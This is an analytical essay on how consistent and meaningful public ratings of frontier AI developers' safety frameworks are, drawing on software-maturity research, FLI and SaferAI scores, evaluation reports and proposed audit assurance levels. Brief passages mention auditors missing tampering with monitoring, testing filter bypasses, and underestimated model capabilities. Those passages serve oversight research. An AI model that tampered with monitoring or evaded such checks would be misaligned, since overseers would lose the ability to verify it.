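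Agreement between assessors, measured by kappa, varied substantially in earlier trials, even with the same assessors and the same method. Agreement also tended to be higher for more capable processes. If that carries over to AI developers, today's safety frameworks may be harder to rate consistently, because most of them score low.

Overall agreement was good, though. In *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997) found high agreement between two assessors on individual attributes and on the levels calculated from them, for the first three levels of the scale. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) found generally high agreement on an earlier draft, but low agreement on one practice. An average over 65 criteria could easily hide a few with low agreement, so it would be better to publish agreement for each criterion.

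These studies tested only the rating step of an assessment. Both assessors heard answers to questions that only one of them might have thought to ask, so two teams working separately could have gathered different evidence. This matters less for SaferAI, since all raters read the same frameworks. But the frameworks run to over 100 pages in total, and two raters might not find the same passages.

*A Process for Robust and Transparent Rating of Study Quality* (Ip, Kitsios and Chung, 2011) reports less encouraging results. Reviewers graded medical studies A, B or C and disagreed about the overall grade 64% of the time. They used A only once in 33 ratings, so nearly all the disagreement was about whether a study deserved a B or a C.

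### Descriptions, training and the number of levels

People have tried to make level descriptions less ambiguous since at least 1963, when the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall developed what are now called behaviourally anchored rating scales. They had head nurses write examples of good and bad nursing. Other nurses then sorted the examples by the quality each seemed to illustrate, and Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that the nurses placed inconsistently and used the rest as anchors. A 1975 review by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis found little evidence that the resulting scales were more reliable than simpler ones, so the procedure may not raise agreement enough to justify the extra work.

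The sorting step would still be a useful test for a rating of AI developers. Someone could take 50 passages from safety frameworks, remove the company names, and ask people to match them to SaferAI's levels. If they often confused 25% with 50%, the descriptions would need rewriting or the two levels would need merging.

Research on marking students' work is more favourable to detailed descriptions. Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they score aspects of the work separately, are specific to the topic, and come with examples or training for the markers. They also concluded that a rubric alone doesn't make judgments valid. SaferAI's ratings have separate criteria and specific checklists, but use the same seven level descriptions for every criterion.

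In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), language models placed political actors on numerical scales, first without written definitions of the scales and then with them. The average disagreement between two models fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points, or about 13%. Most placements hardly moved, but in the comparison of the two models that ran first, about one in five shifted by three points or more. The definitions helped mostly by correcting some large differences, and most of the disagreement remained.

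Badly written criteria can also make careful raters less accurate. *RubricBench* (2026) had people choose the better of two answers by following a rubric. When a language model rather than a person wrote the rubric, their accuracy dropped to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Two raters following the same bad rubric might still agree with each other.

The effect of training is hard to separate from that of other factors. The SPICE trials required all assessors to meet a minimum standard of training and experience, so they can't show how much worse untrained assessors would have done. Jonsson and Svingby's conclusion supports training, but in combination with examples and specific wording.

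Having fewer levels doesn't always improve agreement much. In the invented table, going from seven levels to two raised agreement from 40% to 90%. But Ip and colleagues' reviewers had only three grades and still disagreed most of the time. When Simon and colleagues merged the four categories of the real SPICE scale into three and then two, reliability didn't improve substantially, perhaps because the categories were already far enough apart. SaferAI's scale has more levels, some of them close together, so it might gain more from merging, though this would hide differences between companies.

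### Language models as raters

A language model could score all 780 pairs in minutes and repeat the scoring whenever a company revised its framework. The current evidence comes from other kinds of material, but it gives some idea of what would go wrong.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared a model's scores with those of three experts in chemical and biological safety. The experts scored 50 transcripts for how safely a model had behaved and 50 answers for how harmful they were, without seeing the model's scores. They agreed closely with one another. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between numerical scores, were 0.91 and 0.85.

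The model ranked the items in a fairly similar order to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for the transcripts and 0.63 for the answers. But its scores were higher than the experts' by an average of 24 points for the transcripts and 18 for the answers. El Emam distinguishes association from agreement. Two raters' scores are associated if you can predict one rater's from the other's, even if they never match. A model with this offset might rank safety frameworks fairly well and still put most of them at the wrong level. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix the offset, because it also varied with how bad the experts thought the content was.

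Models may have particular trouble with partial credit. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), people and models checked research plans against rubrics. When people said a plan failed an item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were systematically stricter about whether plans satisfied items, probably because they interpreted partial fulfilment differently. Agreement was 78% to 84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear. Those models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, whether a plan addresses the requirements is much closer to a yes/no question than whether its execution is clear, and people also find the second kind of judgment harder.

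The same study shows why percentage agreement isn't enough. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority on which plan was better at nearly the same rate (75.3% and 73.9%), but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

Anyone validating a model should also hide its scores from the human raters. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.60 between a model and an expert on 180 outputs. The expert filled in a form that already contained the model's scores, and the paper acknowledges that this probably inflated the kappa. SaferAI's reviewers were in a similar position when they looked at their colleagues' scores.

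A model's consistency across repeated runs is separate from agreement between different raters. A rater could run the same model on the same framework ten times and report how often the level changed. If the level never changed, the score would be reproducible but could still be 20 points too high.

For now, models are probably more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for companies' disclosures and found them helpful, but still reviewed everything the agents returned.

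### The same framework, scored again

If a rating is published more than once, each rater also needs to give the same practice the same level each time. Otherwise a company's score can change when its practice hasn't.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had published, while the later ones count only frameworks and use more detailed criteria. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) describes Meta's rise from 14% to 22% as an improvement, but because the method changed, the rise alone is weak evidence of any change at Meta.

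The scores from July 2025 and March 2026 are easier to compare. Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34%, Meta's from 22% to 21% and xAI's from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI's stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind's at 20%.

Anthropic's score can't have changed because of a new framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.2 to May 2025 and the next version to February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues confirm that they scored version 2.2. The lost point must come from a revised judgment, an arithmetic correction, or rounding. The change is small, but it equals Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

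xAI did change its framework, and the final version dropped some specific capability thresholds as well as the commitment to outside testing. That could easily account for two points, though revised judgments might have contributed. Google DeepMind published a new version in September 2025 and kept the same total. Perhaps the changes made little difference, or perhaps gains on some criteria cancelled out losses on others.

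Stelling and colleagues reduce this problem by rescoring the affected criteria when a company updates its framework, then checking the other companies' scores for consistency. They could separate the two causes more clearly by publishing a short log that marks each changed score as "new text" or "new judgment". According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. Several companies had new frameworks by then, so such a log would be more useful than before.

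The Future of Life Institute's own grades are harder to compare over time. Its Summer 2026 edition added two indicators and a new reviewer, and for the first time xAI didn't return the questionnaire. Any of these could have contributed to xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's grade fell. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and its new average of 2.28 appears as a C in the table of grades but as a C+ in the accompanying text.

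## Whether a higher level means better risk management

Two raters can give a company the same level on every criterion and still be measuring something that has little effect on risk. Whether companies with higher scores manage risk better is a question of validity, or how well a score measures what readers think it measures.

### What a high score leaves open

SaferAI's ratings assess whether companies have made commitments, not how good those commitments are. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could therefore score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

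The numbers companies use to define large-scale harm show how much a presence item can miss. The Future of Life Institute collected them for its Summer 2026 index:

| Company | Harm that counts as catastrophic, systemic or severe |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Frontier Compliance Framework) | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
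| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

If a criterion required only that a company put severity into numbers, all three would score the same, even though OpenAI's figure for damage is more than a hundred times the others. OpenAI isn't necessarily more lenient in practice, because none of these definitions gives a number for how likely the harm can be before the company has to stop. Anthropic's figures also closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, so they may reflect the law more than Anthropic's own view of what is acceptable.

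SaferAI's description of a practice at 90%, "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", can make it easy to forget that a framework describes only what a company intends to do. Anthropic got 75% for involving external auditors because it committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, but its policy limited those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without examining whether its safeguards worked. Stelling and colleagues report this restriction, but someone who saw only the 75% wouldn't know about it.

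Public documents can show how firmly a company worded a commitment, whether a later version weakened it, and whether the company failed to publish something it had promised, but they usually can't show whether it keeps its other promises. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) warns that implementation of the twelve published frameworks "can be mixed". A score based on those frameworks can't reflect differences in implementation.

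Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies that do good work but write little about it, and overrate companies that do poor work but write a lot about it. They reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. On this view, a vague or missing commitment is a failure even if the company's internal practice is excellent.

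The need for accountability is a good defence of low scores. Even if Google DeepMind has people who can challenge management's decisions about risk, outsiders can't hold it to keeping them when its framework doesn't mention them. The same argument doesn't justify high scores, because a clear promise can be inadequate or go unfulfilled. A low score is therefore better evidence of poor accountability than a high score is of good risk management.

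The reply also depends on a framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording may suit learning, since nobody yet knows which practices work best. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning, while the EU and California increasingly rely on them for accountability.

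They suggest that companies could become substantially safer by copying their peers' best commitments, but state that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk. The case for treating a higher level as better risk management depends entirely on the same assumption, which hardly anyone has tested for frontier AI.

### xAI's draft, its release and its final framework

xAI is a useful case because it published a highly rated commitment, released a major model and revised the commitment within about six months.

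| Date | What xAI did | Ratings that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to outside testing of safeguards | SaferAI, July 2025: 57% for risk tolerance, 18% overall. Future of Life Institute, July 2025: D+ for safety frameworks |
| July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a model card | Neither of the July 2025 ratings |
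| 20 August 2025 | Published the final framework, without those thresholds or that commitment | SaferAI, March 2026: 13% for risk tolerance, 16% overall. Future of Life Institute: D+ in Winter 2025, D in Summer 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute finished its July grading just before Grok 4 came out. SaferAI wouldn't have counted the release in any case.

Although xAI committed in its draft to share evaluation results, it didn't publish a model card for Grok 4 until August. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. After releasing the model, xAI published a framework that no longer included those thresholds.

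xAI didn't clearly justify the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or had removed an inconvenient commitment. A draft is less binding than a final policy, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, since a model can exceed a benchmark threshold without being able to do much damage in the real world. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, so readers can at least argue with them.

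SaferAI's scores reflected the weaker wording. The draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations, while the final version says "we may notify". xAI's score for escalation procedures fell from 75% to 50%, and its score for external auditors fell from 50% to 10%. The drop in its risk tolerance score is harder to interpret, because the final framework still puts numbers on the harm it is meant to prevent. Part of that drop may have come from SaferAI judging the same kind of statement more strictly.

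xAI's total fell by only two points, even though its score fell from 31% to 21% for risk analysis and from 23% to 16% for governance. Each dimension is a quarter of the total, so these two drops alone would have lowered the total by about four points. xAI's scores elsewhere must therefore have risen. Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20%, although Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which its framework became weaker or vaguer in September 2025. Each of these changes lowered at least one score. For example, the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

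xAI's 57% was a reasonable score for what the draft contained, but the score couldn't show whether xAI would keep the commitment once it had a model to release. One case doesn't establish how often this happens. A better test would be to take every measurable commitment in the 2025 frameworks and check a year later which ones companies had kept, weakened or dropped. If companies with high scores kept more of their commitments, that would be real evidence that the scores predict behaviour.

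### Why ratings of the same companies disagree

SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put it 15 points below. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted research and testing, where Google DeepMind had much more to show.

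The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks add a third view:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Summer 2026 | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |

The Summer 2025 grades were hardly an independent check on SaferAI's scores, because the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a grading sheet that showed SaferAI's score and weight for every criterion, with a space underneath for their own grades. The two companies that SaferAI had scored at 33% and 35% got a C, and the three it had scored between 18% and 22% got a D+.

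By Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute was leaving all the scoring to its reviewers, who put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. They credited Google DeepMind for linking its security levels to an established scale from the research organisation RAND. They praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised the company for not disclosing thresholds and for giving its board no power over release decisions. Both companies had published new versions of their documents in April 2026, so the new order may be due to the revisions as well as the reviewers.

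The reviewers also had a different question to answer. In 2025 the institute gave them these level descriptions:

- **A:** the framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks".
- **B:** it prevents them with a high degree of confidence.
- **C:** it prevents them with a moderate degree of confidence.
- **D:** it prevents them with a low degree of confidence.
- **F:** it prevents them with a very low degree of confidence, or there is no framework.

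This is a described scale for adequacy itself, and it is very hard to check. Someone who thought OpenAI's framework deserved a D instead of a C couldn't point to a passage that separated moderate confidence from low confidence. The grades also fit awkwardly with some of the comments. In the same edition, one reviewer had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". A framework can't do much about a capability nobody has detected, so it is hard to see how that reviewer could have given any framework a C. (The C is an average, and other reviewers may have been more optimistic.)

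Ratings may disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues take this view and call the assessments complementary. The evidence mostly supports them. SaferAI and the 2026 reviewers both rated frameworks and produced similar rankings. The ratings differ widely on Meta when one of them also counts the company's practice.

The other interpretation is that the ratings have weak validity. Readers use all of them to learn how well a company manages catastrophic risk, but Meta's position depends heavily on which rating they use. Such a large disagreement between measures of the same thing is reason to doubt at least one of them.

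These readings are compatible. If the ratings differ because companies rank differently on documents than on practice, SaferAI's score may measure the documents well, but it is a poor substitute for a measure of practice. Readers who use it that way will make mistakes, though with only five large developers to compare, we can't say how often.

### What maturity levels predicted in software

Software is one of the few fields where researchers have compared maturity levels with results. James Herbsleb and colleagues at the SEI published early figures in 1994 from 13 organisations that were using the CMM to improve. Among the organisations that reported each figure, the median rise in productivity was 35% a year and the median fall in defects reported after release was 39% a year. But the SEI had asked for data from organisations with active improvement programmes, and one whose programme had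 failed would have had little reason to send any. The figures are therefore better evidence that such gains were possible than that a typical organisation could expect them.

Later studies controlled for more factors. Bradford Clark (2000) analysed 161 projects with a cost model that accounted for software size and staff experience, among other things. Moving up one level was associated with a 4% to 11% reduction in effort. The effect is modest and concerns cost rather than quality.

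Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter (2000) also looked at quality, in 30 software products from one large company. Products made with more mature processes had fewer defects. The processes took extra work, but having fewer mistakes to fix saved more work than they added. On balance, a 1% increase in maturity went with about 0.3% less development time and 0.2% less effort.

Comparing products within one company removes many differences between companies, but leaves other possible explanations for the improvement. Better tools and more experienced staff could account for part of it if the products with more mature processes were also the later ones. A study of one company also can't show whether its results would hold at other companies.

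Khaled El Emam and Andreas Birk (2000) ran a similar test of the standard that gives each process its own level. They compared how well 56 projects analysed requirements with how those projects performed. The relationship with productivity was strong in organisations with more than 50 IT staff, but the evidence for smaller organisations was weak. Either the scale didn't suit smaller organisations or the practice mattered less there. A rater of AI developers could face the same problem when comparing a small company with Google.

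All of these studies have a selection problem. Well-run organisations find it easier to reach a high level, and they might have produced better software even without the CMM. The ideal test would randomly assign organisations to adopt the CMM or not, but this is hardly practical when adoption takes years.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that higher maturity goes with somewhat better software. They are much weaker evidence that higher scores on safety frameworks go with better risk management. CMM levels were based partly on practice, because appraisal teams interviewed staff and examined records. Software defects are also common enough to count. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, so a company could go years without one because it was careful or lucky, or because its models weren't yet capable of causing one.

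### Chasing the level

Once a level affects contracts or reputation, a company may work on raising its level instead of improving its practices. In 1991, when the US government was using the SEI's method to choose contractors, Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan argued that the grading system was badly flawed because a company's level could depend on a few yes/no answers. This gives a contractor a strong incentive to fix those answers first.

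Watts Humphrey and Bill Curtis replied for the SEI that the questionnaire was only one part of an evaluation and a trained team checked the answers on site. This is a reasonable reply when the team has enough time and access, but someone who rates AI companies from public documents can't make it, because they have no way to check on site.

In *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994), James Bach argued that the Capability Maturity Model had no real theory behind it, that it neglected the people who write the software, and that successful commercial companies would have rated poorly. His most lasting complaint was that the levels encouraged organisations to pursue a higher number instead of better software.

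Defenders had an answer to part of this criticism. The CMM's creators had already conceded that it was not a "silver bullet" and didn't cover hiring or motivating good staff, and the SEI later published a separate model for managing people. This doesn't address the complaint about goals, but the studies of defects and effort partly do, because companies could hardly have got those results by improving only their paperwork. However, a relationship found in companies that were trying to improve may not hold in companies that need a certain level to win a contract.

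Raters of AI developers create similar incentives. SaferAI publishes suggestions for improving every score, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage commitments made mainly for reputation. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's advice may have made G42 safer, but a company helped by the people who wrote the criteria will probably score well whether or not it becomes safer.

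Whistleblowing policies are a more direct example. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort". It advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had. By summer 2026 Anthropic had published its full policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some information about theirs.

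The Future of Life Institute's index also has separate indicators for whether a company's policy on raising concerns is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Its reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Scoring treatment separately is a sensible defence against companies pursuing a higher level for its own sake, since publishing a policy is much easier than building a good record over several years.

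### Evaluation reports that don't support their conclusions

Outsiders can sometimes judge adequacy from public documents alone. Companies publish the results of dangerous-capability tests and conclude from them that a model is safe to release, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, made this check for models released around the middle of 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually didn't explain why the results meant the models were safe. All three would still have passed an item on whether they tested for dangerous capabilities and published the results.

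OpenAI's report on o3, for example, gave results from four biology tests. The model did well on the first, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat the human experts OpenAI used for comparison. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to its "High" threshold for biological risk but hadn't crossed it. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

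Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models' capabilities because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it suitable tools or several attempts.

| Test | First result | Result with better elicitation or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| A set of cybersecurity tests, Meta's model | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) |
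| AI research test, Google DeepMind's model | About 0.15 | About 0.72 (Google DeepMind, counting several attempts) |

SaferAI scored the same subject very differently, giving OpenAI 90% and Anthropic 75% for how their frameworks describe matching the elicitation a realistic attacker could achieve. Stein-Perlman criticised both companies for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks, since real users can often try several times and keep the best result. Both assessments can be correct, because a company can describe elicitation well in its framework and still do it badly.

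Stein-Perlman's findings warrant caution for several reasons. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the examples of poor elicitation are cherry-picked, because companies reveal too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic says its scores aren't directly comparable with METR's. A badly supported conclusion can also still be true. For example, Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, even though the tests Meta relied on couldn't show this.

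One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that the tests are easier than real attacks, which need long-term memory and continued learning. If so, a model could beat experts on a test and still be of limited help to a terrorist. Another asked who decides what a good evaluation is. These are fair objections to any particular verdict, but a company should still explain its own. If OpenAI thought its tests exaggerated the danger, it could have said so in the report.

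One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached much the same conclusion in July 2025, writing that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". Since then, reporting has improved in some ways. By Summer 2026 the institute found that the three leading companies documented structured elicitation, including tests on versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's policy also now requires a risk report every three to six months explaining how the company decided whether to continue development and deployment.

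Companies have also changed the basis of some safety claims. By August 2025, Stein-Perlman was reporting that they had started to rely on their safeguards rather than on their models' lack of dangerous capabilities. For outsiders, judging whether safeguards work is at least as hard as judging whether a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

The 2026 reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, so they measure risk much more directly than a multiple-choice test does. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so outsiders couldn't have warned it about dangers during that time.

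The grades for risk assessment don't show steady progress either. Anthropic's grade went from C+ in Summer 2025 to B in Winter 2025 and back to C+ in Summer 2026. The models and some of the reviewers changed between editions, so the drop may not mean that its testing got worse.

### Testing results directly

Repeating a company's tests with better elicitation gives much stronger evidence of adequacy than reading its policy. Raters can also measure how a released model behaves. The Future of Life Institute does this in a separate domain called "current harms", which combines safety benchmarks with indicators such as privacy, serious incidents and military use.

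Comparing the two sets of grades gives a rough idea of whether companies with better frameworks also get better results:

| Company | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Current harms, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− (no framework) | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (no framework) | C− |
| DeepSeek | F (no framework) | D− |
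| Mistral | F (no framework) | F |

The three companies with the best frameworks also do best on current harms. The pattern does not hold among the other companies, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework of their own but do better on current harms than Meta and xAI. These results are only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model can pass ordinary safety benchmarks and still help an expert build a weapon, and because reviewers who think well of a company in one domain may be more generous to it in the other.

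Tests aimed at catastrophic risk would be more informative. A rater could measure how long skilled attackers take to get past a company's filters, or whether its monitoring detects a staged attempt to steal a model. Such tests can show that a safeguard has failed, but a pass is harder to interpret because a better attacker might have succeeded. Testers would usually need the company's permission and help.

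### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can provide. They argue that publishing more information can't solve the problem alone, because many details about safety and security should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on what auditors can examine and how long they have:

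| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an interface, company statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
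| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

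They call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the problems with framework scores. Auditors at AAL-1 accept most of what the company tells them, so they could easily miss that staff ignore a well-written procedure. At AAL-2 they would look at release checklists and records of past decisions, and ask staff how those decisions were really made. They would also repeat some of the company's evaluations, which could expose poor elicitation or selectively chosen results.

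The levels describe the audit, though, not the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company manages risk badly. It could also confirm that a company follows its own thresholds perfectly even though they are too high. To reduce that danger, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own tests and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. They also want auditors to compare each company with regulations and the industry's best practice, but that helps less when even the best practice is inadequate.

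Readers would have to trust the auditors, because Brundage and colleagues expect the public to get only a summary or a redacted report. They propose safeguards to make that trust more reasonable, such as accrediting auditors, disclosing the auditors' financial ties and, at AAL-3 and above, having someone other than the company pay them. An oversight body would also receive the full reports and could inspect the audits.

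A new model or a change to the software around an old one can undermine an audit's conclusions within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true. SaferAI could do the same with its ratings, letting a company's rating lapse when the company replaces the framework that was rated.

They thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using evidence gathered up to June, found no independent audit at Anthropic and no formal audit at Google DeepMind. By then, the most advanced developers had apparently not reached the level at which an auditor could tell whether they were following their own frameworks.
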